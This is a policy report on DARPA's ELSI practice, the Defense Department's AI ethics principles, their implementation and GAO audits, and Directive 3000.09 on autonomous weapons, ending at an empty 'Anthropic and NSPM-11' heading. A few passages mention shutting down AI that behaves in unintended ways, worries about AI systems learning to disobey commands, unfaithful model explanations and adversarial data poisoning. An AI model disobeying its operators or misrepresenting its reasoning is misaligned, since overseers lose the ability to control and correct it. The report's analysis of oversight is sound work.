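# DARPA's ELSI work and the US Defense Department's AI ethics principles and autonomy policy

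## Who makes AI policy in the US Defense Department, and where does DARPA fit?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the part of the US Department of Defense that pays for early, high-risk research. The Department created it in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and work it funded led to stealth aircraft, the internet and much early artificial intelligence (AI). The Department-wide rules for AI are five ethical principles adopted in 2020, a Responsible AI strategy from 2022, and a directive on autonomy in weapons that dates from 2012. DARPA issued none of these, but it has its own practice, called ELSI.

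ELSI stands for ethical, legal and societal implications, the effects a technology may have on people, their rights and the law. Researchers try to think these through while they are still building the technology. In *Introducing ELSI* (2024), DARPA explains that a team that foresees a harm early can still change the design.

Official documents since late 2025 call the Department the "Department of War". That name is a secondary designation under an executive order of 5 September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the legal name has not changed. The House of Representatives passed a defense bill on 22 July 2026 that would change it (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming*, 2026). In late October, the executive order was still the only basis for the new name (EconoTimes, *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law*).

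### How DARPA works

DARPA has no laboratories. In 2021, about 100 program managers oversaw its budget and spent it mostly through contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). In fiscal 2020, industry did 62% of the work by value and universities did 18%. The budget was then roughly $3 billion a year and had passed $4 billion by fiscal 2024.

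A program manager usually comes from a university or a company, proposes a program, chooses the research teams and sets their milestones. Peer review of proposals is optional, which is unusual for a federal research agency. DARPA's leadership must approve starting or stopping a project, but the manager's judgment carries more weight than it would elsewhere in government. If an idea isn't working, the manager can end the project and move the money.

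DARPA's managers generally stay three to five years, about a quarter of them leave each year, and most projects last about as long as a manager's term. DARPA regards the turnover as a source of urgency and new ideas, while critics see a loss of institutional memory. The critics' concern applies to ethics work as much as to engineering, because a habit that one manager builds into a program can end when that manager leaves.

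The agency also hands off technologies early. It funds basic research, applied research and "advanced technology development", but not the advanced prototypes and complete systems that follow. Another organization, often a military service, has to take over those stages. For example, Rob McHenry, now DARPA's deputy director, started the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as a program manager there, and the Navy later adopted it. DARPA calls the missile "a foundational breakthrough in autonomous weapons". The agency can therefore do much to determine a weapon's technical capabilities years before anyone decides whether the Department may field it.

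DARPA has much less say over policy. Its 2013 charter, the Department of Defense's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)*, makes the director responsible for sponsoring "revolutionary, high-risk, high-payoff research". The director may set procedures for work that the military services do on DARPA's behalf, provided these are consistent with Department policy. The duties listed in the charter give the director no authority to write policy for anyone else. Since 2018 the director has answered to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is two levels below the Secretary.

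### What force each kind of document has

In 2010 DARPA asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a framework to help researchers and officials think through ELSI questions in military research. The resulting report was advisory, so no agency had to follow its recommendations. The Defense Innovation Board, the outside committee that proposed the AI principles in 2019, could also only make recommendations.

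A memo from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary is an order to the people under them. It is quick to issue, and a later Secretary can withdraw it just as quickly. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's AI strategy memo (2026). It gave procurement officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements". Read literally, that includes requirements in the Department's own directives, though Hegseth named none.

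A strategy sets goals and normally leaves the orders to other documents. For example, the Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy came out in November 2023, and the instructions to components followed in separate implementation guidance in March 2024, according to later updates to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. But a title can mislead. Hegseth's memo has the word "strategy" in its subject line, yet it sets many deadlines for named officials and so has the force of a memo.

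A directive sets policy for the whole Department until the Department cancels it, replaces it or lets it lapse. DARPA's 2013 charter, for example, was to expire after ten years unless the Department reissued it or certified it as current. The most important directive for AI is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Under Secretary for Policy's office originated it and the Deputy Secretary approved it, so neither DARPA nor the Department's AI office is its author.

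A presidential memorandum binds the Secretary and other agency heads. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 and rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the previous administration's memorandum on the same subject, which had lasted less than two years. People outside the government cannot enforce NSPM-11 in court, because its final section rules out any enforceable right.

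A statute stays in force when Secretaries and Presidents change, and only Congress can repeal it. In 2003 Congress used one to restrict DARPA's Total Information Awareness program, which aimed to search a very large database for signs of terrorism. Critics in Congress and at the American Civil Liberties Union called the program an invasion of Americans' privacy. In that year's appropriations act, Congress set a binding limit on what DARPA could spend on it. The act also included a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that nobody should use the technology against Americans without proper consultation and privacy safeguards.

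The principles and the directive do not have that protection. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress enacted the bill, a Secretary could no longer drop the review by signing a new directive, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

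### AI Next

DARPA's largest public commitment to AI came before most of these rules. On 7 September 2018, at a symposium for the agency's sixtieth anniversary, its director, Steven Walker, announced the AI Next campaign. DARPA (2018) put the investment at more than $2 billion over several years. That figure covered existing programs as well as new ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, Walker described a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" that included all of the agency's AI investments. That comes to about $400 million a year, a little over a tenth of DARPA's budget at the time.

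DARPA justified the campaign with a history of AI in three waves. In the first, which it dates from the 1960s, programmers wrote down experts' knowledge as rules, as in tax-preparation software. Such programs can do narrow tasks well, but they are fragile and their rules are slow to write. In the second wave, from the 1990s, machines learned statistical patterns from large amounts of data, which produced face recognition and self-driving cars. DARPA wanted to create a third wave, "contextual adaptation", in which machines would recognize an unfamiliar situation, reason about it and adjust.

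DARPA based its research agenda on what it thought was wrong with the second wave of AI. Those systems needed a lot of good data, did not adapt when conditions changed, came with few performance guarantees, and could not explain their results to users. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* added that the ways AI fails were "poorly understood", which made it hard to deploy such systems in the field, where reliability matters most. An enemy could also exploit the failures by corrupting the training data or altering an input in a way that would never fool a human.

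DARPA's *AI Next* counts about 50 programs in the campaign. Walker's plan covered all of the agency's AI work, including Explainable AI, which began in 2017 and paid teams to build learning systems that could explain their results to users. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which began in 2019, funded defenses against doctored inputs. The AI Exploration program funded small projects to test risky ideas. DARPA aimed to start each project within three months of advertising the opportunity, and researchers then had 18 months to determine whether the idea was feasible.

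DARPA now lists AI Next as complete. In 2023 it began AI Forward with workshops on how to build AI that the military could trust. The third wave did not develop as DARPA had planned. Walker argued in 2018 that training a machine for every eventuality was "ultimately impossible" and that contextual reasoning needed something new. The large language models that the Department now buys are second-wave systems by DARPA's classification, trained on enormous quantities of data, but they handle unfamiliar requests far better than Walker's account would suggest. They come from private companies, and Hegseth wants each new one in use within 30 days of its public release. The other complaints about second-wave systems have proved more accurate. For example, a language model will readily give reasons for its answer, but whether those reasons reflect how it produced the answer is still a research problem.

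DARPA did not mention ethics when it announced the AI Next campaign or in its two later descriptions of it. Explanation and reliability were engineering goals, although they overlap with what the Department asked for in 2020 under two of its five ethics principles, "traceable" and "reliable".

The subject came up six months later. As part of AI Next, DARPA (2018) scheduled an AI Colloquium for 6 and 7 March 2019 in Alexandria, Virginia. *DARPA to Tackle Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a preview from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the program included a panel on ethics and law. John Everett, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, called autonomous weapons the "perennial concern" but expected other problems to become more important. One was bias in systems assembled from many machine-learning components, where no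 single result is badly wrong but the errors consistently fall on particular groups. The panel placed no duty on program managers, though, and DARPA's more formal ELSI process came years later.

### The 2018 strategy, the Joint AI Center and their successors

While DARPA was funding research that might prove useful years later, the rest of the Department was trying to get existing AI into use. In 2018 the Department wrote its first AI strategy and set up the Joint AI Center to speed the delivery of AI to all the services. In 2022 GAO reported that the Department had nine AI-related strategies and plans, none of which fully described the resources required or the risks of adopting AI. The Department had also not issued guidance on which of its organizations was responsible for what.

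In 2022 the Department merged the Center into a new Chief Digital and AI Office, and in November 2023 it replaced the 2018 strategy with a new one. It is now unclear whether the 2023 strategy still applies. Hegseth did not mention it in his January 2026 memo, but he ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

GAO's complaint about responsibilities is still open. The new office received a charter in November 2024, but by August 2025 the Department had not issued the directive that would define everyone's role. That month, it moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees DARPA. A year later, officials told GAO they hoped to finish the directive by April 2027. In practice, the Secretary and Deputy Secretary make AI policy by memo, the Under Secretary for Policy's office is responsible for the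 weapons directive, and the Chief Digital and AI Office handles most of the remaining guidance.

### Main documents, 2012 to 2026

- 21 November 2012: the Department issues the first Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems.
- 7 May 2013: the Department reissues DARPA's charter, Directive 5134.10.
- 2014: the National Academies publish the ELSI framework that DARPA had requested.
- 2018: the Department writes its first AI strategy.
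- 7 September 2018: DARPA announces AI Next.
- 2019: the Defense Innovation Board proposes AI principles.
- February 2020: the Department adopts the five principles.
- May 2021: the Deputy Secretary's memo sets out six tenets for carrying them out.
- June 2022: the Department publishes its Responsible AI strategy.
- 25 January 2023: a rewritten Directive 3000.09 takes effect.
- 12 May 2023: DARPA asks outside researchers for ideas in DARPA's *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (2023).
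- November 2023: the Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy supersedes the 2018 strategy.
- 5 September 2025: Executive Order 14347 introduces the name "Department of War".
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth signs the AI strategy memo.
- 5 June 2026: President Trump issues NSPM-11.
- 10 June 2026: the Senate Armed Services Committee finishes its draft defense bill, with rules for autonomous weapons.

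## What do the Department's AI ethics principles say, and how far have they been carried out?

In 2017 the Department started Project Maven, which uses AI to detect and identify objects in images and video. Google was one of the contractors. In April 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. That year the Department's leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for AI. The Board's chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

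The Department had reasons besides the protest to write principles. Its 2018 AI strategy had promised some, and Congress had told the official in charge of AI to develop ethical policies for using it in operations. But the Defense Innovation Board did have the technology companies in mind. The supporting document to its *AI Principles* says that the Department's once strong ties with universities and industry had weakened over thirty years, and that the Department would have to be open about its values to rebuild them.

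The study took 15 months. The Board held two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables, and received almost 200 pages of public comments. More than 100 experts contributed, including Turing Award winners, retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. The Board tested the principles on realistic scenarios in a tabletop exercise and a classified session. On 31 October 2019 it voted to send the Secretary five principles and 12 recommendations.

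The recommendations in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* are more specific than the principles. Half of them concern research and testing: building up AI engineering as a discipline, studying how AI affects deterrence and escalation, making AI results easier to reproduce, setting reliability benchmarks, improving test methods, and funding university research on AI safety. The Board also wanted a senior steering committee, training at every rank, an annual conference, and a review by the Joint AI Center of how well the Department was applying the principles. It asked the Center to sort the Department's uses of AI by risk, so that mature technology could move quickly into low-risk uses while everything else got more scrutiny.

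The Board's first recommendation was that the Department issue the principles in a form that would last. Secretary Mark Esper instead adopted them on 21 February 2020 in a memo, which is easy to withdraw. The Department announced them three days later.

### The five principles, and what the Department changed

Esper kept the Board's five headings and changed the text under each. The Board had written goals that the Department "should" set for itself, while the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* uses the firmer "will". Some of the other changes also make the principles firmer, and others make them weaker.

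| Principle | Board's wording, 2019 | Adopted wording, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" use judgment and answer for "outcomes" as well as use | "DoD personnel" use judgment "and care"; no mention of outcomes |
| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand AI systems | "Relevant personnel" understand them |
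| Reliable | A defined "domain of use", with tests of "robustness" | Defined "uses", with tests of "effectiveness" |
| Governable | "Human or automated" shutdown after "escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to shut down after "unintended behavior" |

"Responsible" means that a person, never the machine, answers for what an AI system does. In the Board's view, officials who design, buy and test a system answer for its quality, commanders and operators answer for how they use it in combat, and after the fighting the military can discipline anyone who broke the law of war. Commanders can take that responsibility only if they know enough about how the system behaves. The change to "DoD personnel" seems to leave out the contractors who build many of these systems. Without the word "outcomes", an officer who used a system carefully could argue that someone else was responsible for a bad result.

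Both versions call for "appropriate" levels of judgment, and The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objected that this was "open to numerous interpretations". The Board had anticipated this complaint, quoting a 2016 statement in which the United States told international talks on autonomous weapons that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon, the mission and how close civilians are. That is a good reason not to set one level for the whole Department, but someone still has to set the level for each system, and the principle does not assign that task to anyone.

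The Board expected "equitable" to matter mostly away from combat. Software that picks people for promotion, for example, could learn from biased records and repeat the bias. The Board avoided the word "fair" because the military does not want its fights to be fair, and it noted that some bias is deliberate, as when a targeting system favors combatants over civilians. The Department's "minimize" is weaker than the Board's "avoid", since a program can comply with some bias left in, but it is also more realistic, because the Board accepted that every system has some bias. By cutting the words about harm to people, the Department broadened the principle to cover cases where nobody gets hurt, such as a maintenance model that overlooks faults in one type of engine.

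To make a system "traceable", its developers have to keep records of the training data and the design, and its users need logs of who used it and for what. The Board also suggested periodically testing a deployed system on made-up cases to check whether it had become biased or brittle. The Department's wording is stronger than the Board's, which asked for an engineering profession good enough that its experts understand AI systems in general. The Department promised that "relevant personnel", which should include a system's operators, would have an appropriate understanding of each capability.

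"Reliable" means that the Department defines what a system is for and tests it for that purpose throughout its life. A "domain of use" would naturally include the conditions as well as the task, since good results on vehicles in desert daylight are little evidence of how a system will perform on vehicles in snow. Robustness is the ability to keep working when the inputs are strange or an enemy has tampered with them. A system can be effective in trials and still mistake a decoy for a real target. Of all the edits, the one to this principle probably matters most to a test engineer.

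The "governable" principle calls for the ability to stop a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Board worried that AI systems on opposing sides might react to each other faster than leaders could resolve the crisis diplomatically. It suggested military equivalents of the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges, such as limits on the force a system may use. The adopted text's phrase "unintended behavior" still covers escalation, but test teams no longer have an explicit instruction to look for it. The text also does not mention automated shutdown, which may be the only kind fast enough in such an exchange.

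Even the Board's version was a compromise. In a footnote, the Board said that the Department already has weapons it cannot switch off or call back after a certain point, and that holding AI to a stricter standard "could constrain the Department". It also called worries about AI systems learning to disobey commands "not unreasonable".

### From principles to tasks

A program manager cannot do much with a sentence about appropriate judgment. On 26 May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a memo on how to put the principles into practice. The Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the adopted text in it and listed six "foundational tenets":

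- Governance: set up oversight in each part of the Department and at the top, with clear policies and incentives.
- Warfighter trust: train users, and build a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: manage risk from design through purchase to use.
- Requirements validation: write responsible AI into the official statement of what a new system must do.
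- Ecosystem: work with allies, universities and industry, and promote shared international norms.
- Workforce: recruit and train people who understand all this.

Unlike the principles, which describe how the AI should turn out, the tenets describe what the organization has to do. Hicks also created a Responsible AI Working Council, with members at about the rank of colonel from the services and the main Pentagon offices. She gave it 150 days, until late October 2021, to produce a final plan. The Responsible AI strategy came out in June 2022, about eight months late.

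The strategy contains 64 "lines of effort", or tasks. According to GAO, it groups them by tenet and assigns each to particular offices. The Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance and provides common services such as training. The military services and agencies do most of the rest, and they have to find the people and money themselves. One of the first tasks they finished was to name or hire a responsible AI lead.

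By April 2026, almost four years after publication, 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of GAO's latest audit. This count is a rough measure of progress because every finished task counts the same, even though appointing a lead takes a signature and building a working test framework can take years.

As adopted, the "governable" principle calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to shut a system down. In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board advised developers to start by cataloging the ways a system could fail, and then to design it so that people can interrupt it safely and isolate a faulty part. The 2021 memo made detection the Department's responsibility by requiring the testing framework under "warfighter trust" to include real-time monitoring. The 2022 strategy then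 divided the work between the Chief Digital and AI Office and the Department's components.

The requirements for a hypothetical program that picks out vehicles in drone video might state that the software must warn the operator whenever the picture differs too much from its training data, and that the operator must be able to turn it off within a second. Testers would feed it fog, snow and painted decoys, count the missed warnings and time the shutdown. Someone would keep counting missed warnings after the program entered service. Without such requirements, the contractor would have no reason to build the warning and the testers would have nothing to measure.

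### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO examined parts of this process in a report published on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten components about one AI project each: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. DARPA was not among them. The projects included target recognition and surveillance processing.

Most of the officials who answered said their teams had taken at least initial steps on the six tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. The answers about particular projects were less reassuring:

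- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) puts it more strongly: no requirements matched them.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

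The six teams that found risks are the least worrying result, because teams are supposed to find risks before a system is fielded. It would be more useful to know whether the other four teams looked for them. The four projects without matching requirements are more serious, because Hicks had ordered the Department five years earlier to write responsible AI into "all applicable" requirements. The three "don't know" answers concern the last step for a governable system, but some of the projects were at an early stage and their teams may not have planned that far ahead.

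The survey shows that these problems exist in major parts of the military, but ten projects are too few to show how common they are. The Department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and GAO said that its results do not generalize to them. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The answers were also self-reported, so an official may have been unaware of an existing monitoring plan.

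Some written responses help explain why. A Marine Corps official said that the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force official said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. This lack of transparency makes it hard to apply the "traceable" principle to commercial AI, which the Department is now buying in quantity.

GAO based its findings about the Department's central coordination on records and interviews, so the sample size does not affect them. Officials admitted that the Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and they blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter, so nothing specifies how often it must meet.

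The Chief Digital and AI Office's Responsible AI Division was also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for it, including an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 the office had filled three.

GAO recommended that the office give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Department agreed to both by email. It had made neither change by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. Officials gave a stronger reason for doubt when they told GAO that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it reorganized. As of September 2025, the Department had also sent GAO no additional information on an older recommendation to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce.

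### The January 2026 memo

By the time GAO reported, "responsible AI" had acquired another meaning. The Department of War's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 has a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Secretary Hegseth used it to reject models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose makers' usage policies might limit lawful military uses. He gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a main criterion in buying AI.

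In 2020 the term covered how the Department itself should behave, whereas Hegseth's section is mostly about what suppliers may not do. He did not mention the five principles or the six tenets in the memo.

Hegseth did not withdraw the principles either, so they formally remain in force. GAO's October report still defines responsible AI as the way the Department implements them, and Directive 3000.09 still refers to them. At least one service also treats older AI guidance as valid. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites both Hegseth's memo and the Department's 2023 AI strategy as its authority. But because the Chief Digital and AI Office has to align older guidance with Hegseth's memo, an official has good reason to follow the memo where the two conflict.

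The most likely conflict is over testing. Under the "reliable" principle, the Department has to test each capability within its defined uses throughout its life. Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new models leaves little time for that, and he listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the Department must eliminate "blockers". An office could meet both the principle and the target by preparing its tests in advance and rerunning them on every new model, but an office with few testers would probably have to compromise on one of them.

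Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that Hegseth wants to remove. The passage on blockers in his memo names neither, but his general instruction there to weigh risks "as if we were at war" leaves officials room to treat both as blockers.

Advocates of speed argue that delay also puts American troops at risk, because they would have worse tools if an adversary fielded better AI first. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, has argued that the Department has used too little AI. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".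 He also complained in a speech that month about committee cycles "measured in months and years", and the late 2022 strategy and the lapsed council partly support his complaint. Newer models are also often more capable and more robust, so a long approval process can leave troops with a less reliable product.

Critics reply that mistakes have different consequences in a weapon. NPR notes that AI researchers and international organizations have long warned that weapons that act unpredictably or with little human control could kill soldiers and civilians and make a war escalate quickly. Releasing a new model sooner does not help if nobody knows how it fails. The 2022 strategy was also based on the idea that safeguards speed up adoption, because troops are slow to use tools they do not trust.

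Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on the use. The Department can safely release a chatbot for summarizing regulations early and improve it in response to complaints, but it cannot safely do the same with software that recommends targets. The Board's proposal to sort uses by risk would have allowed for quick adoption of low-risk uses and heavier testing of high-risk ones. Hegseth's memo does not sort uses this way. It sets the same 30-day goal for new models across all its projects, which range from AI assistants for office staff to agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

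## What does the directive on autonomous weapons require?

Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on weapons that do some of their own targeting, requires testing and legal review for every weapon it covers. A weapon that chooses its own targets usually also needs approval from three senior officials before full development and again before troops receive it. The directive does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each shot.

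People inside and outside the Department have interpreted the directive as more restrictive than this. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) recalls that Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, while some Department leaders treated the review as a barrier to building them.

### The definitions

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by who selects the target. How sophisticated the weapon is does not matter.

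- **Autonomous weapon system:** a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Israel's Harpy drone, which has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).
- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system:** an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example would be a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off.
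- **Semi-autonomous weapon system:** a weapon whose intended use is to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still search for and track possible targets, time its shots and steer itself to impact, as a "fire and forget" missile does.
- **Specific target group:** a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count.

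The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users intend, so some weapons fit both definitions. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike. Just Security concludes that the military reportedly runs a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The directive allows this without senior review, provided the weapon has no mode in which its users intend it to act autonomously. The only difference between the two categories may therefore be a software setting or a standing order.

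### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Weapons in every category must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" sets no fixed level, as in the "responsible" principle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), human judgment here means helping to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

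A commander could therefore meet the standard by sending a well-understood weapon into a defined area for a defined time, even if nobody sees the target before the strike. Officials sometimes describe a stricter rule. In 2026 one told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that Department policy ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may be how the military operates today, but the 2023 directive does not require it, and there would be little need for senior review if it did.

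### From design to fielding

The design and testing rules cover both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon must finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Its controls must show operators what it is doing and how to turn its functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit its technology and data sources.

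Testers must then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for unplanned behavior. If it uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After the weapon is fielded, they check that software changes have not weakened its safety features. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The directive doesn't define that level with a figure, and it leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

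The service or agency that buys or modifies a weapon must also have lawyers check it against domestic and international law, especially the law of war. After that, the question is whether the weapon needs senior review. Four kinds do not:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks;
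- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three exemptions apply only when the targets are "materiel", meaning equipment, so they don't cover a weapon that selects people as targets by itself.

Everything else needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins after the technology has matured and a preliminary design has passed review. Fielding means making the weapon available for operations, rather than for tests or experiments.

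| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
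| Risk | The design limits failures and accounts for danger to non-targets | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, use or surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct bad behavior quickly |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the five principles and the Responsible AI strategy | Use of the AI will be consistent with both |
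| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Any of these four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. The waiver covers only the review, so the general duties to test the weapon and check its legality still apply. Under a law for fiscal 2026, the Department must tell Congress about any waiver.

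The public has little evidence of how strict the reviewers are. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed senior review. In 2023 the Department would not discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required annual reports through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Department approves and deploys.

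### A drone swarm and a scattered tank formation

Just Security describes a case that tests the definitions. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

The first question on the directive's flowchart is whether the weapon falls under an earlier approval or is only for semi-autonomous use. At launch, the swarm seems to be semi-autonomous and so to need no senior review, because an operator chose the target and the directive lists a particular tank formation as an example of a specific target group.

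Once the tanks scatter, whether the drones are acting autonomously depends on how they find the tanks again. If other sensors have followed each tank since the operator chose the formation, the drones are still attacking the operator's targets. But if they will hit any tank within five kilometers, they are acting autonomously, because they are attacking a type of target rather than a specific group, even though the search area is limited.

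The directive's definitions don't make clear whether the drones are semi-autonomous when they find several tanks and their software estimates which ones belonged to the formation. A semi-autonomous weapon may use autonomy for "identifying potential targets", but its operator must select the targets. The directive defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target" or a specific group for engagement, and the software's estimate fits both this definition and "identifying potential targets".

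The rule for missiles that lock on after launch also leaves the question open, because it relies on tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets. A 20-minute-old location and a scattered formation lower that probability, but the directive sets no minimum.

Under the design rules, a swarm that cannot complete the attack as the commander intended must ask the operator or, if the enemy is jamming its radio, break off. This works only if the commander's intention was clear. "Destroy that formation where it stands" and "destroy those tanks wherever they go" would lead to different results, so the commander should specify which is meant before launch. If the swarm went on to break the law of war, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

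Suppose the Army wants the drones to hunt for any tank in the area. The swarm now has an autonomous mode, uses lethal force and is not defending a base, a crewed platform or an uncrewed vehicle, so it needs senior review at both stages. If the Army has already fielded the swarm as a semi-autonomous weapon, commanders may not switch to the new mode without that approval.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still take "autonomous weapon system" to mean the drone or missile, although the software that directs it may soon select targets and order strikes without an operator. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would apply to such software only if the software counts as a weapon. CSIS wants the definition to include it, which would close a gap but still leave out software that only recommends targets to a person. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States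 struck a girls' school that it had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Even under the wider definition, a strike on a wrongly labeled building would not need senior review if a person had selected the target.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 directive distinguishes AI from autonomy and requires AI in weapons to follow the five principles and the Responsible AI strategy, neither of which existed in 2012. As Kahn notes, the directive also makes clear that adding autonomous functions to a weapon can trigger senior review, even if the weapon has been in service for years.

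The flowchart and the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group are new. The group includes policy, legal, testing, engineering and AI staff. It prepares cases for the senior officials and, on request, advises a military service on whether a weapon needs review.

Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the update, told Breaking Defense that one aim was "clarifying the language" (*DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, 2023) and that the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements". Another official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", according to the Department website DoD ManTech.

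That is mostly right, but two changes loosened the rules. The 2023 directive exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels from senior review, which some of them would have needed under the 2012 directive. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 text has no equivalent, although its general rule about breaking off an engagement covers some of the same cases.

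Many critics think clearer wording does not address the main problem. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. They doubt that such weapons can reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or keep civilian harm in proportion, and they ask who would be responsible for a mistake. The US government opposes a ban and argues that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. Whether each side is right depends on the weapon and where the military uses it, which is a reason for case-by-case review. But the Department keeps its reviews secret, so outsiders cannot judge their quality.

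### Anthropic and NSPM-11

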